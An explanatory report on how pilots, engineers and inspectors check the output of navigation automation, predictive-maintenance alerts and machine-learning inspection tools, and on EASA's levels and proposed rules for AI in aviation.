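# Human validation in AI-assisted flight navigation and aircraft maintenance: what it adds and where it fails

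## What a human check is

A human check is a step at which a person must accept, reject or correct a machine's output before or while it takes effect. Pilots check the output of navigation systems, such as computed routes. Mechanics and engineers check the possible damage that inspection systems mark. They also check the results of health monitoring, which collects and analyzes sensor data on the condition of aircraft parts, and of predictive maintenance, which uses such data to forecast failures so that staff can act before a part fails.

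Suppose an airliner's crew receives a new clearance, which is air traffic control's permission to fly a particular route. The pilot flying, who directs the flight path, types it into the flight management system (FMS), the onboard computer that holds the route and guides the aircraft along it. The pilot monitoring, who checks the flight path, compares the computed route with the clearance before the crew lets the FMS steer by that route. If the computed route is missing a waypoint from the clearance, the mistake is easy to see and takes seconds to fix.

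An engineer often has a harder job because no document gives the right answer, as the clearance did for the pilot. Suppose a health-monitoring system alerts an engineer that vibration in a helicopter's gearbox has passed a limit. Opening the gearbox will ground the helicopter and may reveal no fault, but if it stays shut, the helicopter may fly with a cracked gear. The engineer can look for a loose sensor, review past readings or test the oil for metal particles, and must then weigh the evidence and decide. If mechanics open the gearbox, the helicopter can fly again only after its release to service, a statement signed by authorised staff that the mechanics did the work properly and the aircraft may fly.

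### Checking and validating

People often call this kind of step "human-in-the-loop validation", but engineers already use "validation" to mean showing that a system suits its purpose before it enters service. A manufacturer validates an FMS design once for all the aircraft that will carry it. The crew still checks each route the FMS computes, because even a well-validated FMS will compute the wrong route if a pilot types in the wrong waypoint.

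Machine learning developers also use "validation" to describe a step in building a model. Issue 02 of the Concept Paper on AI, the 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines a "validation data set" as data for tuning a model's settings, such as the number of layers in a neural network. It defines a separate "test data set" as data for measuring how well the finished model performs, and neither step involves a pilot or a mechanic.

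The meaning of "human-in-the-loop" is not much more settled. A European Union expert group's self-assessment list for AI developers distinguishes a human in the loop, on the loop and in command. EASA chose not to use those categories in Issue 02, and it expects applicants who do use them to define them.

### Approving, supervising and repeating

Both opening cases are approvals, in which the machine's output has no effect until a person accepts it. EASA classifies this as Level 1, where the end user makes the decisions with the system's support and carries out all the actions. Approval can catch any output that conflicts with something the person knows or can look up, but not an error the person shares. If a pilot mishears the clearance, types in the misheard version and then compares the display with a note of that same version, everything will match. Approval also misses problems for which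 the system produces no output. An engineer who reviews every vibration alert can reject the false ones, but this review won't reveal a crack that triggers no alert.

Supervision means watching a machine that acts by itself and being ready to step in, as a crew does with an autopilot. At EASA's Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, while the end user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. A supervisor can catch errors that did not exist when the crew approved the plan, such as an autopilot changing mode during a descent and levelling off too high. (A mode is the rule the autopilot or autothrottle is following, such as holding an altitude.) But the deviation must show on a display or out of the window and leave enough time to respond. Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper (2026) extends the draft guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human end user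 may be remote or absent during the operation. If nobody is watching, there is no human check during the flight, even if someone reviews it afterwards.

An independent check is a check made from separate evidence by someone who has not relied on the output in question. For example, a second inspector might examine a set of turbine blades without seeing the first result, or a pilot might work out the expected fuel burn from printed tables before looking at the computer's figure. This means doing the work twice, but it can catch errors that look plausible. It can also catch what the machine missed, because the second inspector examines the blades the machine passed as well as those it marked.

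How much an independent check can catch depends on how separate it is. EASA defines "independence" differently depending on context. In safety assessment, independence makes it less likely that one cause defeats two functions together. In assurance, it means dividing responsibilities so that the developer of a requirement is not the only person to validate it. Two data sets are independent if they share no data and are statistically unrelated. An independent human check needs a different person and different data. Two pilots who read the same out-of-date chart share a source of error, so they will probably agree.

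People often combine these forms in daily work. Within an hour, a pilot monitoring may approve a route, supervise the autopilot as it flies the route, and independently estimate the fuel at the destination. The aim of each form is trapping, which means noticing and correcting an error before it has consequences.

### Rule-based automation and machine learning

Rule-based automation is a system whose behaviour engineers wrote out in advance. Examples include a conventional autopilot and a gearbox monitor that raises an alert whenever vibration passes a fixed limit. In machine learning, developers fit a system's behaviour to data instead of writing the rules themselves. For a system that looks for cracks in X-ray images, they might collect thousands of images that people have labelled "cracked" or "sound". A cost function measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and a learning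 algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that distance. This produces a function from images to answers without anyone writing its details.

A system labelled "AI" could be either of the two, since EASA counts logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI along with machine learning. Issue 02, however, applies only to machine learning. Its use cases include damage detection in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermographic images, corrosion inspections scheduled according to how an aircraft has flown, and camera-based guidance for landing. At an EASA conference, the Lufthansa Group described its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant built on a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots. In 2026, EASA judged that AI was moving from research and experimentation into practical use in aviation.

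An AI model differs from an autopilot less in repeatability than in how much anyone can know about its output beforehand. EASA calls a system deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs, and a model that developers freeze at the end of training can meet that definition as well as an autopilot can. The agency does not currently accept applications that keep learning in operation. Kirwan points out in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) that a software analyst can fully explain conventional code, however complex. A machine-learning system is probably explainable only to a data scientist, and neural networks become harder to understand as their layers multiply.

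One property that engineers want from a trained model shows the problem. EASA calls a model *f* stable if a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x and x′ are two inputs, such as two X-ray images of the same part, and δ and ε are small positive numbers. In a stable model, a slightly darker exposure would not change the score for "cracked" from high to low. A rule with a fixed limit can also flip from "no alert" to "alert" on a tiny change, but the engineer knows where the limit is. With a trained model, testers usually have to search for the places where the answer flips, and they may not find them all. The model may also give a wrong answer on inputs unlike its training data, such as a rare surface finish photographed in unusual light, and the mechanic would see nothing on the screen to distinguish it from a right one.

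Most research on human checks concerns rule-based automation, and its findings may not all apply to machine learning. One reason to apply them is that the checker is still human. Kirwan recounts that radar operators in the Second World War missed signals after a certain time on the job, even though they had every reason to stay alert. Such limits do not depend on the machine's design. Some researchers go further and hold that AI is essentially more automation. Kirwan thinks this may stop being true between EASA's Levels 2A and 2B. At Level 2A, "cooperation", the system follows a division of tasks fixed in advance. At Level 2B, "collaboration", the person and the system share an understanding of the situation and can redivide the tasks as they work. When Kirwan was writing, in January 2025, no AI-based system in civil aviation worked at Level 2B.

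The case against is that the checker may not know enough to spot an error. Pilots learn an autopilot's logic in training, so they can often tell when its behaviour is wrong. Kirwan argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow the computations of an opaque AI system unless designers add an explanation of them. The errors can also be hard to predict. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe general-purpose AI as "jagged" because leading systems in February 2026 could answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in an image. Newer models may well count better, and neither task comes from aviation. The unevenness still matters to a mechanic using a language-model assistant, because a good answer about a difficult fault is weak evidence that the next, simpler answer is right.

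On balance, findings about attention, such as how well people watch a machine that seldom fails, are a fair guide to machine learning if the task and failure rate are similar. Findings that depend on people understanding the machine's logic are a much poorer guide. Percentages are the least transferable, because the share of errors that pilots caught in one simulator is specific to that display, workload and set of errors.

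### How machines and checkers go wrong

A miss is a real fault that the machine fails to report, such as a cracked gear tooth that triggers no vibration alert. A false alarm is a machine's report of a fault that does not exist, such as an alert from a loose sensor on a sound gearbox. With the same sensors and analysis, lowering the alert limit generally reduces misses and increases false alarms. Which error is preferable depends on the consequences of each. A false alarm takes up hours of inspection, and it does further harm if engineers ignore the next alert because of it.

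A person checking a machine can make omission errors or commission errors. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, airspeed decays on the approach and no warning sounds, so the crew does nothing, although the airspeed indicator shows the loss. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output despite evidence against it, as when a crew shuts down the left engine on the advice of a diagnostic aid while the gauges show that the right engine has failed. If the machine misses a fault that nothing else in the cockpit or hangar could have revealed, the person has not made an omission error, because they had nothing to check the machine against.

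Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A pilot monitoring is complacent if, after watching the FMS manage hundreds of descents correctly, they stop comparing the altitude with the clearance altogether. A pilot who only checks less often may not be complacent, since a very reliable system needs fewer checks than a poor one. EASA similarly distinguishes reliance, which leaves the end user free to exercise oversight, from excessive reliance, which it calls over-reliance. Missing a failure does not prove that a crew was complacent. A researcher who claims it was needs a standard for how much checking would have been enough.

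Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence justifies. For example, an inspector sees a dark line on an X-ray but signs off the part without another look because the image-analysis system marked it as sound. The bias is the excess weight the inspector gives the system's output, and signing off the part is the resulting commission error.

Complacency and automation bias overlap, and writers do not always distinguish them. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), noted that researchers had typically treated them as independent. They reviewed experiments on both, which predate today's machine-learning tools, and proposed a single explanation based on attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, used a simulated decision aid and linked automation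 bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. They looked at the first failure after a run of correct advice, the kind a crew or mechanic is most likely to meet. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in a 2025 presentation by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), defines automation bias more loosely as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which is broad enough to include complacency.

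These failures matter more as automation increases. According to a NASA presentation on automation failures, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the automation works correctly and greater problems when it fails.

### Kinds of evidence

Studies of human checks measure different outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Some measure safety, meaning accidents and injuries. Many more measure error detection, meaning whether somebody noticed a fault or a wrong output. Others measure only delay and cost, and a maintenance programme that cuts delays may have no effect on safety.

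Calculation can show how much a second check would add, given assumptions about error rates and independence. Experiments in cockpit simulators and on inspection tasks can show what causes people to overlook an error, because the researchers planted the error and know the right answer. Observers on routine airline flights can count how often crews trap errors, but only among the errors the observers notice. Service records of health monitoring and predictive maintenance can show how many faults, false alarms and delays operators had, but seldom what would have happened without the system.

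Accident investigations can show in detail how a check failed, but they give no failure rate, because nobody investigates the thousands of flights on which the same check worked. Surveys and voluntary reports can show what pilots and mechanics believe and what problems they have met, but not how common those problems are. Skill tests can show whether people can still do by hand the work they are supposed to check. Trials of a new display, procedure or training course can show whether it improved detection and, if researchers measured again later, whether the improvement lasted.

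## Where people check the machine

### The navigation checks on a flight

The flight management system (FMS) and autopilot on today's airliners are rule-based automation. Pilots begin the navigation checks at the gate. Airlines divide these checks between the two pilots differently, but the order is broadly similar.

The crew first checks that the FMS has current data and the right starting position. Its navigation database, which stores waypoints, airways and procedures, needs replacing every 28 days, and a page on the FMS shows its validity dates. A pilot who skips that page may not notice an old database later, because a waypoint that has since moved still looks normal on the map. The inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers, needs the starting position. The pilots compare the position on the screen with the coordinates of their parking stand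 on the airport chart, which can reveal a swapped digit or a west longitude typed as east.

Next, the crew loads the route. A pilot can type it in, or the airline can send it by data link. According to AviationPros' *Universal Avionics Receives EASA Certification for Connected FMS Upgrade*, pilots of some business jets and regional aircraft can also view and update the FMS flight plan from a tablet, on the ground and in flight. The upgrade is a data connection, not AI, but it changes what the crew has to check. Electronic transfer avoids typing errors, but it also removes one occasion when a pilot reads every waypoint. If the route on the tablet is wrong, the FMS will have the same error, and comparing the two will show only that the transfer worked.

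The pilots therefore compare the route with the clearance and the chart. The clearance can reveal a missing waypoint or the wrong departure procedure. The chart gives the course, distance and altitude limits for each leg of a procedure, so pilots can use it to find a leg that is wrong in the FMS. Distances are especially useful because waypoints in different parts of the world can share a name, and picking the wrong one from the list may turn a 40-mile leg into a 4,000-mile one. Neither comparison will reveal a mistake in the published data if the chart and the database come from the same supplier.

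The pilot who did not load the route then confirms it against what they heard on the radio, their own note of the clearance and their own copy of the chart. This can catch a misheard clearance as well as a typing error, but it is worth much less if the second pilot learned the clearance from the first. A controller who listens to the crew's readback may also catch a mistake that both pilots made. Crews repeat the confirmation in flight, when one pilot enters a change and the other agrees to it before the FMS follows it.

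Once the autopilot is flying the route, the pilots also have to know which mode it is in. A strip at the top of each pilot's main display shows the active modes and any that are armed, meaning ready to take over later. When the strip changes, one pilot reads the new mode aloud and the other checks it. For example, a pilot may press the approach button and expect the autopilot to turn towards the runway along a radio beam, but if the mode has not armed, the aircraft will fly straight through the beam. Only the strip shows whether the mode has armed. Calling out modes won't reveal a wrong target, though. A crew that has selected 4,000 feet instead of 5,000 may see the correct modes all the way down, so they must also compare the selected altitude with the clearance.

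The crew also compares the FMS's computed position with other sources. An FMS usually combines satellite signals, the inertial system and radio beacons on the ground. Pilots can tune a beacon and compare its bearing and distance with the map, and near the airport they can use the runway's radio beam or look out of the window. A disagreement can reveal inertial drift or false satellite signals from a hostile transmitter. A tablet with its own satellite receiver is a poor check for false signals because they can mislead the tablet and the FMS in the same way, so a ground beacon is a much better check.

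### AI aids in the cockpit

Few AI-related cockpit products have reached pilots, although Siff (2026) reported in *AI Comes to the Cockpit* that more than a dozen companies had them in development. In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation.

The product closest to certification at that time was PilotEye, a machine-learning system meant to detect hazards such as drones, gliders and aircraft without transponders (the radios that report an aircraft's position to others) in camera images. The Swiss company Daedalean developed it with Avidyne, an American avionics manufacturer. The pilot confirms a detection by looking in the direction the system indicates. If PilotEye misses a glider that has no transponder, no other instrument is likely to show it, so the only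 remaining check is the pilot's lookout, which is lost if the pilot looks outside only after an alert.

PilotEye's certification has been delayed repeatedly. Avidyne applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in December 2021, according to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. By June 2025, the FAA and EASA had completed two of their four audits, and approval was expected at the end of that year, according to AIN's *situational intelligence certifiable ai empowering pilots* (2025). EASA's AI programme manager has mentioned early 2026 as a possible date for an AI-based traffic detection system, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. It is unclear whether the regulators have since approved PilotEye.

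Daedalean has also built a landing aid, which EASA uses as a worked example in its concept paper. A camera on the aircraft's nose films the view ahead, and a neural network finds the four corners of the runway. Conventional software then calculates how far the aircraft is left or right of the correct path, and how far above or below it. The example covers light aircraft flying by day in good visibility. The guidance appears only on a display, and the pilot decides whether to follow it.

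The prototype's display lets the pilot quickly judge the guidance by showing an enlarged picture of the runway, marked with the corners that the network found. If those marks lie exactly on the real corners, the guidance should be accurate. If one lies on a taxiway, the pilot can see the mistake without knowing anything about neural networks. The pilot can also look at the runway itself, because the aid is for use only in good visibility.

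The landing aid's software switches the guidance off if the images are too unlike its training data or if its estimate of uncertainty is high. This removes some wrong outputs before the pilot sees them, but not those for which the uncertainty estimate is wrongly low. Even when the guidance is only shown on a display, EASA assumes that a failure could contribute to a "hazardous" condition, the second most serious category in aircraft certification. Connecting the aid to an autopilot, which Daedalean's tests did not do, could make a failure more serious. The pilot would then be supervising a machine close to the ground, with less time to notice a wrong corner.

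Camera systems might also help with the position check. Daedalean is developing a way to determine position without satellites, according to the helicopter magazine Vertical. A camera system that recognises the ground would provide a separate check against false satellite signals, provided its software did not use satellite positions to narrow its search.

#### Suggestions and warnings

Some aids give the pilot a suggestion or warning that is harder to check by looking outside. EASA describes a possible system that recognises radio frequencies in a controller's speech and suggests them to the pilot. The pilot must check each frequency before tuning the radio by hand or accepting the suggestion. One expected benefit is help when the audio is poor, but this is also when the pilot has least evidence for the check, since they may not have heard the number clearly. They can still look for it on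 the chart or ask the controller to repeat it. EASA warns of complacency and over-reliance with this system.

SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) describes a machine-learning warning system that has reached simulator trials. The system predicts unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway with problems such as too much speed or too steep a descent. It was trained on flight recordings of Airbus A320s from airlines including Iberia and Pegasus. In the simulator, it uses data from between 10 and 4 miles before the runway. If it predicts an unstable approach, it shows the crew a text message but does not recommend a response.

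The crew can compare such a warning with the speed, descent rate and flap position. But these show the aircraft's present state, while the warning is about the next few minutes, so a pilot who sees normal readings can't be sure that the warning is false. Pilots in the project's focus groups doubted that they needed the system because, they said, they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to correct it. Their opinion doesn't show how many they miss. SafeTeam also found that the data came from too few airports and airlines to show how the system would work elsewhere, and described the technology as still in its "discovery phase".

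If a passenger falls ill or the weather closes the destination, the crew must decide where to divert, comparing airports by distance, weather, runway length and medical help. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on FOR-DEC AI, a decision aid that compares a crew's options. It is named after a method that many airlines teach, in which pilots work through facts, options, risks and benefits before they decide. The developer says the pilot remains the decision-maker. The pilot can check the recommended airport against weather reports and fuel figures, and may find that its runway is closed. It is harder to notice that the best airport is missing from the aid's list, because the pilot would first have to draw up their own.

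Language models are also entering flight planning. In July 2026, Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026), a supplier of charts and flight-planning software, was previewing a connection between ChatGPT and its app for private pilots that lets users ask for flight plans and refuelling options. Its chief executive called general AI "confident, but often wrong" when announcing the company's wider AI strategy. The company promises that its system will show the reasons for every recommendation, and it planned its first products for airlines and business aviation for later in 2026. Customers will choose how much human control to keep over important decisions, so one airline might require a dispatcher to approve every change the software proposes, while another lets some through automatically.

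#### Systems that act

EASA describes an experimental Boeing system that taxis an airliner between the gate and the runway. The system converts the controller's spoken taxi clearance into a route. The crew compares the displayed route with what they heard and confirms it before the aircraft moves. The system then steers, brakes and controls the thrust, and it stops for obstacles or goes around them. The pilot who would normally steer watches instead and can take over at any time.

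In one step of this sequence, the system reads the clearance back to the controller automatically, without prior human approval. The crew monitors the exchange but can correct an error only after the system has transmitted it. If the system has misheard "Bravo" as "Delta", the controller may notice in the readback, and the crew may notice on the radio or the map. The crew must also check things the route doesn't show, such as whether the airport map is current, whether a taxiway is closed by notice and whether the weather suits the system.

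EASA invented an example of a still more capable system because in 2024 it knew of no compelling one outside research. The example, Proxima, is a virtual co-pilot for an airliner with only one human pilot. In EASA's scenario, the autopilot fails during the descent into Frankfurt, and the pilot flies by hand while Proxima enters changes into the FMS, talks to air traffic control and deals with failures. On an ordinary flight, a second person would confirm those FMS entries, but here the only person who could is busy flying the aircraft. Proxima can also monitor the pilot, which might catch some human errors, but that doesn't replace a human check on Proxima.

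By contrast, an automatic landing system that needs no pilot is already widespread in light aircraft. Comoglio (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Reaches 2,500 Aircraft Across 15 Models*, reported more than 2,500 installations, with the first certifications on twin-engine jets in 2026. Autoland is for emergencies in which the pilot can no longer fly, and a passenger can start it with a button. The passenger approves the decision to land but probably cannot check the choice of airport or the approach. Giving up that check may be worthwhile when nobody on board can fly the aircraft. The number of installations is also weak evidence about machine learning, because conventional autopilots were landing airliners decades ago.

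### A predictive-maintenance alert

Suppose the sensors on a business jet show that one engine's exhaust gas has become slightly hotter on each of the last 20 flights. Higher temperatures can indicate wear, but a faulty sensor can produce the same trend. The aircraft sends its readings to software on the ground, which compares them with those from earlier flights and raises an alert.

The software may be rule-based automation or machine learning. EASA noted in 2024 that operators already collected data on aircraft components and that conventional algorithms could easily process much of it. In February 2026, NBAA, the American business aviation association, still described AI-assisted algorithms for predicting part replacements as under development. Research has moved faster. Pavlyuk and Alomar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Aircraft Maintenance*, found 696 publications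 from 1984 to 2024, with rapid growth after 2018. They left out industry reports, so the total doesn't show how many operators use the technology.

People have to decide when a trend becomes an alert. The head of one maintenance company told NBAA that his staff typically act when a model gives a 70–80% probability of failure within a set period, when a reading approaches the manufacturer's limit, or when several related readings get worse together. Other operators may choose different criteria.

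#### Triage

The alert goes first to an analyst, who usually works for the organisation that manages the aircraft's airworthiness. Pavlyuk and Alomar describe this organisation as responsible for trend analysis, technical records and estimates of a part's remaining life. The analyst can compare the hot engine with the other one and check fuel flow, vibration and whether mechanics have recently changed a sensor. If only the temperature has risen and it jumped on the day of a sensor change, the sensor is the likely cause. If fuel flow has risen too, an engine fault is more likely.

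The analyst also has to know whether an alert concerns airworthiness or reliability, a distinction made by a consultant quoted by NBAA. If a part falls short of an operator's reliability standard but is still within the limits in the manufacturer's maintenance manual, the aircraft is still airworthy. The operator can dismiss a reliability alert and accept the risk of a cancelled trip. If a reading has passed an airworthiness limit, staff must either have evidence that the reading is false or do the maintenance the manual requires.

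Dismissing an alert at this stage may leave little record. No mechanic has worked on the aircraft, so there is no completed task to sign and no new release to service, only the alert in the monitoring software and whatever note the operator's procedures require. If the analyst writes only "false alarm", nobody can tell later whether they examined the other engine or just recognised a frequent nuisance alert. Recording the readings, the reason and the analyst's name would let a colleague reconsider the decision if the trend continued.

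#### Troubleshooting and repair

If the analyst takes the alert seriously, the maintenance organisation investigates. Pavlyuk and Alomar make this organisation ultimately responsible for diagnosing failures, though in unusual cases it can ask the airworthiness managers for help. Mechanics might test the temperature sensor and its wiring, then look inside the engine with a borescope, a small camera on a flexible tube. These checks provide the first evidence from the engine itself. They can show that the model detected a real problem but misidentified its cause, or that there is no visible damage.

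A clean inspection doesn't always prove the alert was false, because the damage may be out of the camera's reach or still too small to see. The mechanics can repair the sensor, replace the worn part or, if the approved limits allow, defer the work and let the aircraft fly. In the meantime, dispatchers may restrict its use or ask for closer monitoring. A maintenance specialist told NBAA that his team often recommends acting sooner if an aircraft is about to visit a remote place or fly on a tight schedule. This is sensible planning, but it is based as much on the consequences of a breakdown as on its likelihood.

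After mechanics finish the work, authorised staff sign the release to service. The maintenance record then shows the task, the result and who signed for it. The signature covers only the work, so someone who signs for a new temperature sensor is not confirming a prediction that the engine will last another 500 hours. Unless the operator links the original alert to the mechanics' findings, the analyst may never learn which alerts were right.

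#### Predicting corrosion

An example from EASA shows how the same check can work for planning corrosion inspections. Maintenance programmes now set fixed inspection intervals across a fleet and occasionally adjust them based on what inspectors find. A machine-learning model could instead estimate the corrosion in each area of each aircraft, using data that might include rainfall, temperature, de-icing fluid, pollution and whether the aircraft has carried seafood. Engineers would receive either a regular report or a warning when the estimated corrosion in an area passed a chosen threshold.

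The planning engineer can reject the system's request for an inspection, or order an inspection it has not requested. The first decision is easier because a request gives the engineer a specific case to check against where the aircraft has flown and what inspectors found on similar aircraft. When a low corrosion estimate justifies a later inspection, nothing draws attention to that area, and nobody may look at it for months. An engineer who reviews only the requests can catch unnecessary early inspections, which take time and may damage parts that mechanics have to remove for access. That engineer is not checking for wrong delays, which are more dangerous because they let corrosion grow.

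EASA says a later version could schedule the inspections without involving anyone at the airworthiness organisation. People would still inspect the aircraft, but only where and when the software scheduled an inspection.

### Possible damage in inspection images

Software that marks damage in images is used later, once the part is in front of an inspector. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists support for visual inspection and troubleshooting among the concrete uses of AI in aviation. EASA's detailed example is thermography, which finds damage by differences in heat. An inspector warms a composite part, such as a rudder, and photographs it with an infrared camera in a cooler room. Trapped water or separated layers change how the part holds and conducts heat, so they show up in the picture.

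A machine-learning system would highlight suspicious areas and suggest the type and severity of any damage. It could also show earlier repairs and the largest damage the manufacturer allows there, which inspectors now look up in handbooks. The inspector then decides whether the part is sound, has allowable damage, or needs a repair or closer inspection. EASA mainly hopes the system will make the work more consistent, since much maintenance happens at night and people's attention varies over the day.

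Before using the system, the maintenance organisation would have to show that it works on test pieces. Manufacturers already define such pieces, with artificial defects of known type and size, for calibrating ordinary inspection equipment. EASA proposes that the trained model should classify all of them correctly. Each configuration would be limited to the structures it was trained for, just as human inspectors may only examine those they are qualified for. The test is a useful minimum requirement, but passing it doesn't show how the model will classify a kind of damage that the test pieces don't include.

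The inspector may dismiss a mark after examining the image, taking another one or testing the area by a different method, such as ultrasound. The signed inspection record shows the inspector's conclusion but need not show what the software marked. An organisation that wants to trace mistakes would therefore also have to keep the original image, the marks and the model version. It would need to keep the unmarked images too, because any missed damage will be in them.

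The images an inspector looks at matter more than who signs off. Suppose an inspection produces 1,000 images, of which ten show damage. The software marks 50 images, including nine of those ten. Checking only the marked images takes an inspector 25 minutes, at 30 seconds each. The inspector can reject the 41 false alarms and confirm the nine real cases, but cannot find the tenth, however careful they are.

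An inspector who looks at all 1,000 images has a chance of finding the tenth damaged part, but needs more than eight hours at the same speed. That part is also the only one among 950 unmarked images, all of which the software has in effect passed. EASA warns that inspectors may check less thoroughly where the system shows no defect. In practice, they would then be reviewing the marked images, even if the procedure still required somebody to open every file.

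Inspectors can reduce this problem by recording their own findings before the software shows its marks, which makes their first look an independent check. They can then use the marks to find what they overlooked. This saves no time on the first look, so it gives up much of the reduction in workload that EASA expects from such systems. A quicker arrangement is to review every marked image and a random sample of the others. In the example, a sample of 95 unmarked images would have only a one-in-ten chance of including the damaged part. Over many inspections, though, such samples would let the organisation estimate how often its software misses damage, which it can't do from the marked images alone.

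## What regulators require of the human check

An inspector who uses image software today works under rules that predate such software. These rules cover who must inspect critical work and who may sign the release to service, but not how to treat the software's output. EASA published its first concept paper on machine learning in 2021, but by September 2026 its plans for AI still consisted of guidance and one formal proposal. The guidance has some force for manufacturers because EASA already applies it to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product.

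### Who decides and who acts

EASA classifies an AI application by how it divides the work between the system and the person. The overview EASA gave Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 has four levels, from 0 to 3. Two secondary accounts describe the finer steps: Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article from an aviation-training publisher, and mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03.

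| Level | What the system does | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | A person, who does not deal with the system directly | A person |
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive | The person | The person |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | The person | The person |
| 2A | Does its part of a fixed division of tasks | The system in its part, and the person can override it | Both |
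| 2B | Shares a goal with the person and redivides the tasks | Either, and the person can override the system | Both |
| 3A | Works with full authority while a person can still step in | The system | The system |
| 3B | Works with no person involved | The system | The system |

The important boundary for the human check is between Levels 1 and 2. A simple test is what happens if the person does nothing. If the aid that picks radio frequencies out of a controller's speech only suggests a frequency, the radio stays as it was when the pilot ignores the suggestion, so the aid is at Level 1. If the aid tuned the radio itself and left the pilot to change it back, it would be at Level 2.

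The same applies to an engine alert. At Level 1, the software proposes a borescope inspection and a planner decides whether to order it. At Level 2, the software could schedule the inspection for the next night, and it would go ahead unless the planner cancelled it. The planner might spend the same time looking at the same screen in both cases, but if the planner were distracted and did not respond, the inspection would be delayed only at Level 1.

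Software that marks damage in images is formally at Level 1, but by this test it is closer to Level 2 for the images it leaves unmarked. The level describes the role the designer gave the person, which may differ from what the person does on a busy night.

The first approvals will probably be at Level 1. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun warnings as a likely first use, followed by traffic detection. The head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050.

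### How serious a failure may be

Aviation engineers use development assurance levels, not the AI levels, to account for how much harm a failure could do. These run from A to E and set how much evidence a manufacturer must produce about a system's design and testing. On a large aeroplane, a system normally needs level A if its failure could be catastrophic and level B if it could be hazardous. A hazardous failure must also happen less than about once in ten million flight hours, which is far too rarely for anyone to show by flying a prototype and counting the errors.

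In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expected to restrict applications that use machine learning in items at assurance level A or B. It also ruled out the common practice of giving an item a lower level because an independent part of the design would cover for its failure. The agency planned to revisit the restriction as it gained experience. These limits allow many aids that a pilot can check against the view outside, but not a neural network that alone keeps an airliner lined up with the runway in fog. Small aircraft may need a lower assurance level for the same category of failure, so a landing aid for light aircraft could be easier to approve than one for airliners.

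It is unclear whether Proposed Issue 03 changes the restriction. EASA's announcement covers Level 3 and additional AI techniques but does not mention criticality. According to mefby, the draft would allow a one-level reduction in assurance for a system shown to make flying safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not be allowed for the most catastrophic failures or below a set floor. This would relax the 2024 position on reductions, but it would not necessarily mean that EASA would accept machine learning at level A or B. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026, and the final text may differ.

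A lower assurance level means less evidence about the system, so pilots and mechanics might have to catch more of its errors. An applicant who wants a lower level should show the overall benefit using the checking that crews do in practice, because assuming that a pilot catches every wrong output would make almost any aid look safe.

### The proposal of November 2025

EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote them in response to the European Union's AI Act and says they are meant to maintain the current level of safety. Because they would apply across aviation, they describe general duties rather than, for example, how a pilot should confirm a route. Unmanned Airspace, a drone industry news site, reported that the proposal addresses Levels 1 and 2.

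EASA told Halldale that the people using a system must understand its limitations and be able to intervene safely. It considers explanation and human-centred design the main ways to achieve this. The explanation has to suit the user, as the landing aid's marked runway picture does. According to mefby, the proposed Issue 03 separates explanations for end users from the more detailed technical explanations that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need.

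EASA first treated over-reliance as an ethics question, but in November 2025 slides that ICAO published, the agency moved it to the human-factors guidance. This seems a better place for it. An ethics assessment can identify that inspectors might rely too heavily on image software, but a human-factors specialist can also change the order of the work so that inspectors record their own findings first.

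The proposal also covers expertise in the industry and among the authorities that oversee it. In its September overview, EASA lists training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery as parts of a workable human role, and warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. For the auto-taxi system, an authority might ask whether a pilot who has been watching for ten minutes can take over in time when the system turns towards a closed taxiway.

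Once a system is in service, the organisation using it would have to define performance indicators, look for deviations and keep traceable records. Records of how often staff override the system could help, if someone also checks whether the overrides were correct. The proposal keeps EASA's ban on systems learning in operation, so developers would introduce each new version through a documented change. This also helps the human checker, because the system will behave on the aircraft as it did in the pilot's training until the next update.

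The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can trace how they reach their outputs. Taken literally, this position would exclude most of Level 2. Autopilots already change modes without crew approval, which counts against the association's position, but less so for neural networks, because pilots can't learn their logic in the same way. The association's case is therefore strongest for systems that act quickly and give the crew little to compare with their output.

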